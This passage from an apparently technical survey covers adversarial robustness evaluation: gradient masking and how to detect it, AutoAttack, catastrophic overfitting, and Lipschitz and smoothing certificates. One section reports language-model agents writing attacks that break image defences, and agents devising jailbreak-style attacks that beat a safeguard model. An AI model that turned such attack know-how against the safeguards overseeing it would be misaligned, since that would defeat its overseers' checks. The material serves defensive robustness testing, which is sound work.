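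Without this division, the difference is less clear. Examples from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time, nearly as often as adversarially trained networks fooled each other, although the sensitivity maps of adversarially trained and ordinary networks hardly overlap. Examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Wang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the number of sensitive pixels. In their explanation, a perturbation made on an adversarially trained network uses a few regions to which an ordinary network also responds, while one made on an ordinary network relies on many pixels that an adversarially trained network ignores. They do not report how strongly similarity correlates with transfer, so how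 accurately the maps predict transfer for a new pair of networks remains unknown.

The fixed threshold is another weakness. As with structural gradient alignment, multiplying a network's logits by ten can leave its map blank, which makes its similarity to every other network zero.

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) provides independent evidence for the general pattern. The study used image networks to predict brain responses to photographs. Perturbations that changed one ordinary network's predictions often did not change other networks' predictions, while perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred more consistently.

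Wang and colleagues also compared eight purifiers, which try to remove adversarial perturbations before classification. Three use simple filtering or compression, and five use diffusion models, which remove noise in repeated steps. Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so their sensitivity maps come from random changes to the image. A pixel value scores 0 if the purifier's output barely responds to any of five such changes, and −1 if the output always moves in the same direction although the input moved both ways. Otherwise it scores 1, the only score that counts as sensitive.

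All pairs of purifiers had positive similarities, but this is weaker evidence than it is for classifiers. For purifiers, the values 1 and −1 represent categories rather than directions, and they need not occur equally often. If two purifiers each marked 60% of the pixels as 1 and 20% as −1 at random, their expected similarity would be about 0.2.

The transfer results are stronger. PGD examples made with a small diffusion purifier as the substitute, with gradients averaged over five random runs, fooled the eight purified systems 58% to 96% of the time at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Ordinary PGD, which ignored the purifiers, succeeded 16% of the time on average. Against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, examples made with the diffusion substitute succeeded 64% of the time, while those made with a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7% of the time. All these systems used the same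 ResNet-50 classifier, and the attack had access to its gradients. The experiment therefore shows that a secret purifier offers little protection when the classifier is known, but it did not test systems where the classifier is secret too.

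## Recognising when a flat measurement hides a vulnerability

Gradient masking occurs when input gradients are small or useless although adversarial examples lie nearby. It makes the first-order distance rule overestimate the distance to the boundary, and it makes robust accuracy look too high because attacks miss adversarial examples. For example, the purified systems in Wang and colleagues' study would have looked fairly robust to a tester who used only ordinary PGD, but PGD with a diffusion purifier's gradients fooled them most of the time.

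### Saturated probabilities

As the two-pixel example showed, scaling up the logits shrinks a confident network's loss gradient but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) tested how badly this can mislead an attack by multiplying the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by factors from 1 to 100. They attacked each version with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy was 0% for the original network, but at a factor of 100 it was 93%, the same as clean accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the original network still fooled the scaled versions every time.

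The attack fails because the slope of the loss has vanished. Walter and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of curvature, but PGD works on linear functions, which have no curvature either. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of a rival class rounds to zero once its logit trails by more than about 104. When the logits are scaled by 100, an original margin of about 1.04 is enough for this. The loss gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

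The symptoms of saturation are a loss very close to zero on almost every image and a robust accuracy suspiciously close to clean accuracy. To test for it, a tester can attack the margin instead of the loss, or divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Neither method changes the network's predictions, so any extra adversarial examples it finds also fool the original network.

### Steps without a useful derivative

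Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels, which are 0.067 apart. The rounded value is constant between thresholds, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can still push about 47% of the pixels across a threshold in the harmful direction. Each of these pixels changes by 0.067 after rounding, so the average change across all pixels is 0.031, the same as without rounding. A linear classifier therefore gains no protection on average.

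A gradient of zero is suspicious if the margin changes over a step as long as the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) address this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with an attack that runs the rounding as usual in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a component's output is close to its input, as with rounding or noise removal, the attack can skip the component in the backward pass. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation in both passes worked far less well against one defence and not at all against another.

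Random components in a defence can also hide a vulnerability by making gradients noisy. For example, a defence may resize each image by a random amount, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. Suppose the noise in each component of the gradient is five times as large as the component's average. One draw then gives the correct sign for only 58% of the pixels, and the resulting step has 16% of the full effect on a linear score. Averaging 25 draws raises these figures to 84% and 68%. If repeated gradients at the same image disagree, an evaluator can test for this problem by averaging more draws per step until the attack stops improving. Athalye and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation.

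Some defences run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies many Jacobians, so the gradient may vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attack then searches over $z$ without differentiating through the loop.

### Flat at the input, steep further on

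A correct gradient can also mislead, as it did at the point (0, 0.5) in the two-input example, where PGD needed a random start. A wide plateau is harder to escape. If the margin stays constant over the first half of the budget in the harmful direction, random starts will usually land on the plateau too, because random noise hardly moves an image in any particular direction. One-step and iterated attacks may then both fail until the budget is much larger, at which point accuracy drops suddenly. To look for such a plateau, a tester can use gradient-free attacks that make large changes, or start PGD from an adversarial example made on another network.

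### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by the defence's own design. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defences claimed to withstand.

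| Defence | Dataset | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Yes | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Yes | 55% |
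| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | No | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | No | 15% |

The budgets differ, so the table does not rank the defences. For example, cascade adversarial training was tested with half the budget used for adversarial training with PGD. The table gives results for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend without adversarial training, though all three could be combined with it. Defense-GAN's 55% is less reassuring than it looks. Athalye and colleagues found that its underlying principle has an accuracy of 0%, and that only imperfections in the defence stopped their theoretically optimal attack from working in practice.

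### Checks in a useful order

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients. Together with the need to adapt an attack to each defence, these suggest an order of work that starts with the cheapest checks:

1. **Compare a one-step attack with an iterated one.** Iterated attacks should do at least as well. If the fast gradient sign method fools the network more often than PGD does, PGD is probably stuck. The number of steps should then increase until robust accuracy stops falling.
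2. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that image only one class, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If measured accuracy is higher, the attack is broken.
3. **Attack without the network's gradients.** A tester can use queries, transfer examples from another network, or sample 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of these finds adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed, the gradients are misleading.
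4. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** This means finding out what each component does to the gradient, and then replacing, averaging or bypassing it. If the system also rejects suspicious inputs, the attack has to get past the detector as well.

The scaled ResNet-18 shows why one check isn't enough. On images whose gradient is exactly zero, the one-step attack and PGD both fail, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. If PGD starts at the original image, it also fails at larger budgets, so accuracy stays far above zero and the second check reveals the problem. Transferring adversarial examples from the original network reveals it too.

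Checks like these have become routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports that the robust accuracy of a defended ResNet-18 fell as PGD took more steps, up to 200, and as the budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255. This is expected of a network without masking, but Athalye and colleagues warn that the symptoms may not reveal every case of masking. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which also calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each has converged.

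### AutoAttack

Many evaluations fail because someone chose a poor step size or loss function. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD with an automatic step size and cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations
- the same method with a scale-free loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 iterations each
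- the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses up to 5,000 queries but no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% of the images correctly classified, but only 50% are classified correctly under both, robust accuracy should be estimated at 50%.

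APGD, the automatic version of PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget, so it can cross the whole allowed region in one step. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The attack therefore searches widely at first and more finely later, without anyone tuning it for the network.

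The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the others have 5 and 2, the loss is $-3/6 = -0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this loss unchanged, at $-30/60$, but reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.05 to about $10^{-13}$. The loss is positive when the network misclassifies the input. It needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four.

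AutoAttack is good at catching overconfident logits and badly tuned attacks, and its Square Attack component can expose a defence whose gradients are useless. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from earlier papers and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. But its attacks do not adapt to the defence. The standard version does not average over random components or replace steps that have no useful derivative, and it was not built to evade a separate detector. Square Attack helps in some of these cases, but its 5,000 queries may be too few for a large image. AutoAttack is a strong baseline for an ordinary differentiable classifier, but only a first test for a system with purifiers or random components.

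AutoAttack measures only whether the class changes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) point out in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that it stops once it finds an adversarial example and does not maximise the cross-entropy loss. PGD is better suited to measuring how large the loss can become within the perturbation budget.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) makes the evaluation faster by initialising APGD with cross-entropy and then switching to the scale-free loss. The best version also begins by moving away from the class the network ranks tenth, and it nearly matches the targeted attack with only one run. The table shows the robust accuracy of adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks under each attack at 8/255, with the running time in seconds.

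| Dataset | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scale-free | Hybrid | APGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% (272) | 68.23% (276) | 67.44% (275) | 67.29% (1,938) |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% (213) | 39.59% (216) | 38.94% (215) | 38.81% (1,241) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% (732) | 66.21% (739) | 64.72% (742) | 64.02% (4,965) |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% (648) | 32.52% (647) | 31.40% (648) | 31.28% (3,294) |

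On CIFAR-100, using only cross-entropy as the attack loss would overstate robust accuracy by more than five percentage points, even though these networks were not designed to mask their gradients. The hybrid attack is useful for frequent testing during development, but the study does not show whether it would help against a defence with masked gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also develop during training without anyone intending it. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step of the attack needs another gradient, so researchers have tried training with the one-step fast gradient sign method instead. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that this can work. With random starting points, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes to a robust accuracy of about 45% against PGD at 8/255. In some runs, however, accuracy against PGD suddenly collapsed to about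 0%, often within a single pass through the training data, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting. (Robust overfitting is a slower problem, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on test images.)

A curve shows how a network can resist a large step but not a smaller one. Let $t$ be the distance moved in the attack direction as a fraction of the budget, and suppose the margin is

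$$g(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2.$$

The fast gradient sign method moves in one step to $t = 1$, where the margin is 1 again, so the attack fails and produces no training error. At $t = 0.5$ the margin is −0.5. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget finds a mistake after its first step, where the margin is −0.125. The gradient at the original image is large enough in this case to show that the boundary is close, giving a first-order estimate of 0.17 for a true distance of 0.21. The accuracy against the one-step attack is misleading because the attack jumps over the misclassified region.

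Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed in 2020 that the main reason for the failure is that the network becomes highly non-linear within the budget. They saw this even in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradients at an image and at a random point nearby normally point in similar directions, but after the collapse they are nearly unrelated, so a low cosine between them is a useful warning sign. They also found that random starting points help mainly by making the perturbations shorter. If each pixel starts at a random point within the budget, moves by 1.25 times the budget and is then clipped, the typical L2 length is about 11% shorter than that of a full signed step. This makes the collapse less likely at a given budget but does not prevent it at larger ones.

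A later study by Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues offers an explanation for why training leads to such a curved surface. They added a faint pattern to each training image that was easy to learn and predicted the class, but was not enough for robust classification by itself. Catastrophic overfitting then occurred at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual. They argue that the network learns a shortcut, in which it keeps using fragile features that help on clean images and curves the surface enough to hide the resulting weakness from the one-step attack. This fits the idea that ordinary training rewards fragile features, although an experiment with artificial patterns can't show how much of the collapse on ordinary images has this cause.

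One-step adversarial training needs testing with an iterated attack throughout the run, because robustness may collapse after the last measurement. A one-step test, like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014, would not reveal the collapse.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Flatness over the weights raises a related problem, because some researchers expect networks in flat minima of the training loss to be more robust. Walter and colleagues examined this idea using a measure called relative sharpness. For one image it is

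$$\kappa = \lVert w \rVert^2 \sum_j \hat{y}_j(1 - \hat{y}_j) \sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where $w$ contains the last layer's weights, $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability of class $j$, and the $\phi_i$ are the values that the last layer receives. It equals the squared norm of these weights times the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to them. A low value means that the loss is flat.

The middle factor depends only on confidence. For two classes it is 0.5 at the decision boundary, 0.18 when one class has a probability of 90%, and 0.002 at 99.9%. In the earlier two-pixel example with a margin of 2.6, multiplying the logits by ten makes $\lVert w \rVert^2$ a hundred times larger but reduces the middle factor from 0.13 to $10^{-11}$. The relative sharpness falls by a factor of more than 100 million, although the decision boundary does not move.

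#### The proof that flatness protects locally

Although relative sharpness concerns the weights, it can limit the effect of a change in the input. The last layer multiplies $\phi$ by $w$, so changing $\phi$ slightly has the same effect on the logits as a suitable change to $w$. Walter and colleagues assume that the earlier layers have a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that an input change of length $\delta$ moves $\phi$ by at most $L\delta$. They also assume that $\phi$ has a length of at least $r$ and that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. For an input change of length at most $\delta$, their 2025 preprint gives the bound

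$$\text{increase in loss} \le \frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,kmL^6,$$

with $k$ classes and $m$ values in $\phi$. Lower sharpness reduces the first term but not the second. Even a perfectly flat loss therefore gives only a limited radius within which the loss must stay low.

The preprint's bound omits a factor of $\lVert w \rVert^3$ from its second term. For example, in a network with one input $x$ and logits $50x$ and $-50x$, moving from $x = 0.5$ to $x = -0.5$ raises the loss from almost zero to 50, but the printed bound limits the increase to 0.67. With the missing factor, the guaranteed radius shrinks as the weights grow. The correction strengthens the main conclusion, because making a network flatter by scaling up its last layer gives no lasting protection.

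#### What happens along an attack

Walter and colleagues trained ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one experiment, they ran weak 25-step L2 attacks with a total budget of 0.025, and measured the loss along the same paths in versions of each network with logits scaled by factors from 0.25 to 50. At the largest factor, the loss stayed almost constant and then rose abruptly. Images with lower initial sharpness usually had a wider flat region, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

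For two classes and a scaling factor $s$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-sg})$, where $g$ is the original margin. If $s$ is large, the loss is almost zero as long as the margin is positive, and it rises steeply once the margin becomes negative. The flat region therefore ends at the decision boundary, which scaling can't move.

In a second experiment, Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose quickly, peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, although the loss remained high. The attack ended in a flat region where the network confidently misclassified the input. For WideResNet-28-4, they found the same rise and fall in four earlier layers, using estimates from 500 images. The pattern resembles the one in the MNIST attack that Storm and colleagues followed across a ridge.

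An adversarial image that fools the network can have low measured sensitivity, which means a small further change is unlikely to alter the wrong answer. Someone who measures sensitivity without knowing the correct class can't tell this flat region from one where the network is right.

Stutz and colleagues found a similar scaling problem with another common measure of flatness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over the weights was 1,990 for their adversarially trained ResNet-18. It fell to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, without any change in robustness. They also measured flatness by changing each layer's weights by an amount proportional to the overall size of those weights, and recording how much the loss on adversarial examples increased. Networks that were flatter by this second measure did tend to have a lower loss on adversarial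 test images. However, the measure can't replace an adversarial attack as a test of robustness, because it requires running an attack at every set of weights.

### Testing defences with language-model agents

Adapting an attack to a defence takes expert work, which is one reason weak evaluations persist. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work by themselves. They collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples within the budget. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its original value.

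The agent had to run the defended network correctly, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack, and then extend this to an iterated attack. Human testers get stuck at the same four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model on real defences in the first version of the study, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

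Most failures happened before any attack began, because the agent could not run or convert complicated research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. In the later stages, masking was the main obstacle. One program replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction. When an iterated attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

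| Model or system | Real defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the conference version, published later in 2025. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first version gives inconsistent counts of 6 and 9 real defences, or 12% and 18%. The gap between the columns shows that understanding a textbook defence is much easier than attacking the original code. A successful attack does not always refute the published defence, because Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions or poor settings.

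These results are already old for such a fast-moving field, and agents may now be able to do more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents such as Claude Code, given more than 30 earlier methods to build on, devised new attacks on language models, the best of which succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safeguard model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Attacking a language model is a different task from breaking an image defence, but the result shows agents improving attack algorithms as well as applying them. A tester can easily verify an agent's successful attack by running the network on the images the agent produced. If the agent fails, the tester still has to find out whether the defence held or the code never ran properly.

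## Bounding sensitivity over a whole neighbourhood

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Ruling out every attack requires a limit on how fast the margin can fall anywhere within the perturbation budget, and the gradient at the image doesn't provide one. In the earlier example with the margin $2 - a^2 - b$, the distance to the boundary estimated from the gradient at (0.5, 0.5) was a third larger than the true distance. By the mean value theorem, the change in the margin equals the perturbation times the gradient at some unknown point along the path, so a proof has to allow for the steepest gradient in the region.

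A Lipschitz constant bounds how sensitive a network is across a whole region of inputs. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ on a region if its outputs for any two inputs there differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned this constant into a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. If the logits have the Lipschitz constant $L$ in the L2 norm, a perturbation of length $r$ moves the vector of logits by at most $Lr$. The margin falls fastest if the top logit drops and its rival rises by the same amount $s$. The vector then moves by $\sqrt{2}\,s$ and the margin falls by $2s$, so the margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}Lr$. It stays positive as long as

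$$r < \frac{g(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a margin of 0.8 and a constant of 1, the certified radius is $0.8/1.414 = 0.566$. An attacker must move the input at least this far to change each of the two logits by 0.4.

Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Once $L$ is known, certifying a new image takes one forward pass. The certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stable prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the stated radius. Unlike the result of an attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

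### Why multiplying layer norms gives loose bounds

The easiest way to bound $L$ is to multiply the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices, since ReLU and most other activation functions have slopes of at most 1. Three layers, each with a largest singular value of 3, give a bound of 27. With a margin of 0.8, the certified radius is then only 0.021.

The true constant may be much smaller than the product, because the layers' steepest directions need not line up, and the product's error compounds with every layer. Suppose the first and third layers triple the first coordinate and halve the second, while the middle layer halves the first and triples the second. The true constant is then at most 4.5, and the radius is at least 0.126.

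Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the product bound was on a small convolutional network trained without regularisation. They estimated that the bound was 39.9 times the network's true constant. That figure may be too high, because they inferred the true constant from the largest gradients they could find. Replacing the true global constant with a separate one for each image would have tightened the bound by only another factor of 1.13, so most of the looseness came from multiplying the layers' constants together.

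### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which analyses the layers together. A simple network might have one input $x$, two hidden ReLU units that receive $x$ and $-x$, and an output that adds the two units. This network computes $|x|$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each layer has a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2.

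Now let the input change by $d$ and the outputs of the two units by $v_1$ and $v_2$. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, which means that $v_1 d - v_1^2$ and $-v_2 d - v_2^2$ can't be negative. The output changes by $v_1 + v_2$, and

$$d^2 - (v_1+v_2)^2 = (d - v_1 + v_2)^2 + 2(v_1 d - v_1^2) + 2(-v_2 d - v_2^2).$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most $|d|$, which proves the exact constant of 1. LipSDP automates such proofs by using semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, to look for the multipliers (here 2 and 2) that give the smallest provable constant.

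Fazlyab and colleagues obtained bounds that almost matched the true constants for networks trained on MNIST. The most accurate version of their method has a variable for every pair of hidden units, or about 500,000 for 1,000 units. This version also has a soundness problem. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites published counterexamples and uses a version with one variable per unit, which avoids them. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than layer products, despite recent progress.

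Proving the bound only near one image can also tighten it. In the $|x|$ network at $x = 1$, the second unit receives −1 and stays off for any change smaller than 1. Without that unit, each layer has a single weight of 1, and even the product bound is exact. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, apply this idea to fully connected networks and typically get constants two to three times smaller than the global ones. The calculation has to be repeated for every image, and its result holds only for changes small enough to keep the inactive units off. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also uses information about the region around an input to tighten L2 bounds.

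### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates the local constant instead of bounding it. For one image and one rival class, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
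3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the image's margin by this estimate. The score can't exceed 5, the radius of the sampled region.

The third step relies on extreme-value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end point, so its fitted end point can serve as a guess at the largest gradient that the sampling missed.

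The scores were usually plausible. For ResNet-50 and randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 score was 0.299, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.647. But on Inception-v3, when the target was the least likely class, the score exceeded the length of a successful perturbation for 25% of images, which a valid lower bound can never do.

This kind of estimate can't be a proof, because the samples may miss a steep region that takes up a tiny share of the volume. The problem is worse in high dimensions. If points are sampled uniformly from the ball, half of them lie more than 4.998 from a CIFAR-10 image. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of only 0.195, so the samples contain almost no direct information about the gradients between the image and the boundary.

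In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample places a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 steps per unit. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER gives it the highest possible score. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so it violates CLEVER's assumptions, but replacing its jumps with narrow ramps gives it one. As the ramps get narrower, the true constant grows and the chance of sampling a ramp shrinks. Goodfellow also warned that rounding inside a computer can silently have the same effect.

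Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturated probabilities, and it samples far enough from the image to escape small flat areas. It is also meant for network designers, who know every component and can skip a staircase function in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues do in their attacks. Weng and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet for ImageNet. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with pixels reduced to three bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer raised the score. This answers the objection for masking that the tester knows about. The score is still an estimate rather than a bound, so a high score can't rule out a steep region that nobody sampled.

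### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

One can also design a network to have a bounded Lipschitz constant, rather than computing a bound once the network is finished. If every layer has a norm of at most 1, the product of the norms, which bounds the network's constant, is also at most 1. But layers that shrink most directions leave the network with tiny margins. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector regardless of how the layers' directions line up.

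Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. The first adds a penalty during training that pulls the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. The second computes the weights from unconstrained parameters $\theta$ using a formula such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^{\top})$, which is always orthogonal. For two units, this matrix is a rotation, and training only chooses the angle. The third uses an optimiser that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

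The activation function also matters. The ReLU network for $|x|$ needed a norm of $\sqrt{2}$ in both layers, and scaling each norm down to 1 would leave only $|x|/2$. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use activations that preserve the size of the slope, such as taking absolute values or sorting pairs of units. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, are harder to adapt because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

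In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the largest networks of this kind, with up to two billion weights. Their blocks contain no attention or convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one position in four directions, and rotates the channels back. It then multiplies the channels by a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The optimiser updates the orthogonal matrices directly, using an approximation that takes little compute, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

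A known Lipschitz constant is of little use without large margins, so training has to encourage them. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ to every wrong class's logit during training, so the network must classify each image correctly by a margin large enough to certify a radius of $\epsilon$. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

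Errors in the software can still invalidate a certificate. If power iteration stops early, for example, $L$ is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report a demonstration in which a flawed certifier declared an MNIST model robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificate allowed. Gram iteration doesn't underestimate $L$ when stopped early, because it approaches the singular value from above. LipNeXt doesn't need to estimate the norm of its orthogonal matrices, but it trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on how close to orthogonal they stay.

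### Certificates from curvature

A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the margin may fall at the maximum rate from the very start, even if the gradient at the image is small. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the actual gradient and bound how fast it can change. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, a perturbation of length $r$ lowers the margin by at most $\lVert\nabla g\rVert r + \tfrac{1}{2}Mr^2$. Setting this equal to the margin gives the certified radius

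$$r = \frac{-\lVert\nabla g\rVert + \sqrt{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + 2Mg}}{M}.$$

For the example margin $2 - a^2 - b$, the point (0.5, 0.5) has $g = 1.25$, $\lVert\nabla g\rVert = 1.414$ and $M = 2$. These values give a certified radius of 0.616, compared with a true distance of 0.666. The largest radius that a local Lipschitz constant can certify is 0.541, because the constant must be at least as large as the gradient norm at the steepest point of the region.

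Curvature gives the larger radius only if $M$ is small enough. The method also needs smooth activation functions, because a ReLU network's gradient changes in jumps and so has no finite $M$. Entesari and colleagues compute $M$ layer by layer, which brings back the compounding problem of layer products. They reduce this problem by comparing only the image with other points, rather than every pair of points. For the tanh function at an input of 2, this lowers the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 0.582. The same bound on curvature can sometimes prove the opposite, that the class must change within a certain distance, if the gradient is too steep for curvature to cancel the fall before the class changes.

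### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any base classifier, even one with a staircase in front of it. It creates a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most common classes under the noise, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. As Brau and colleagues explain, $\Phi^{-1}$ of each probability has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ with respect to the image, whatever the base classifier is. The difference between the two values can therefore fall by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, which gives the L2 radius

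$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

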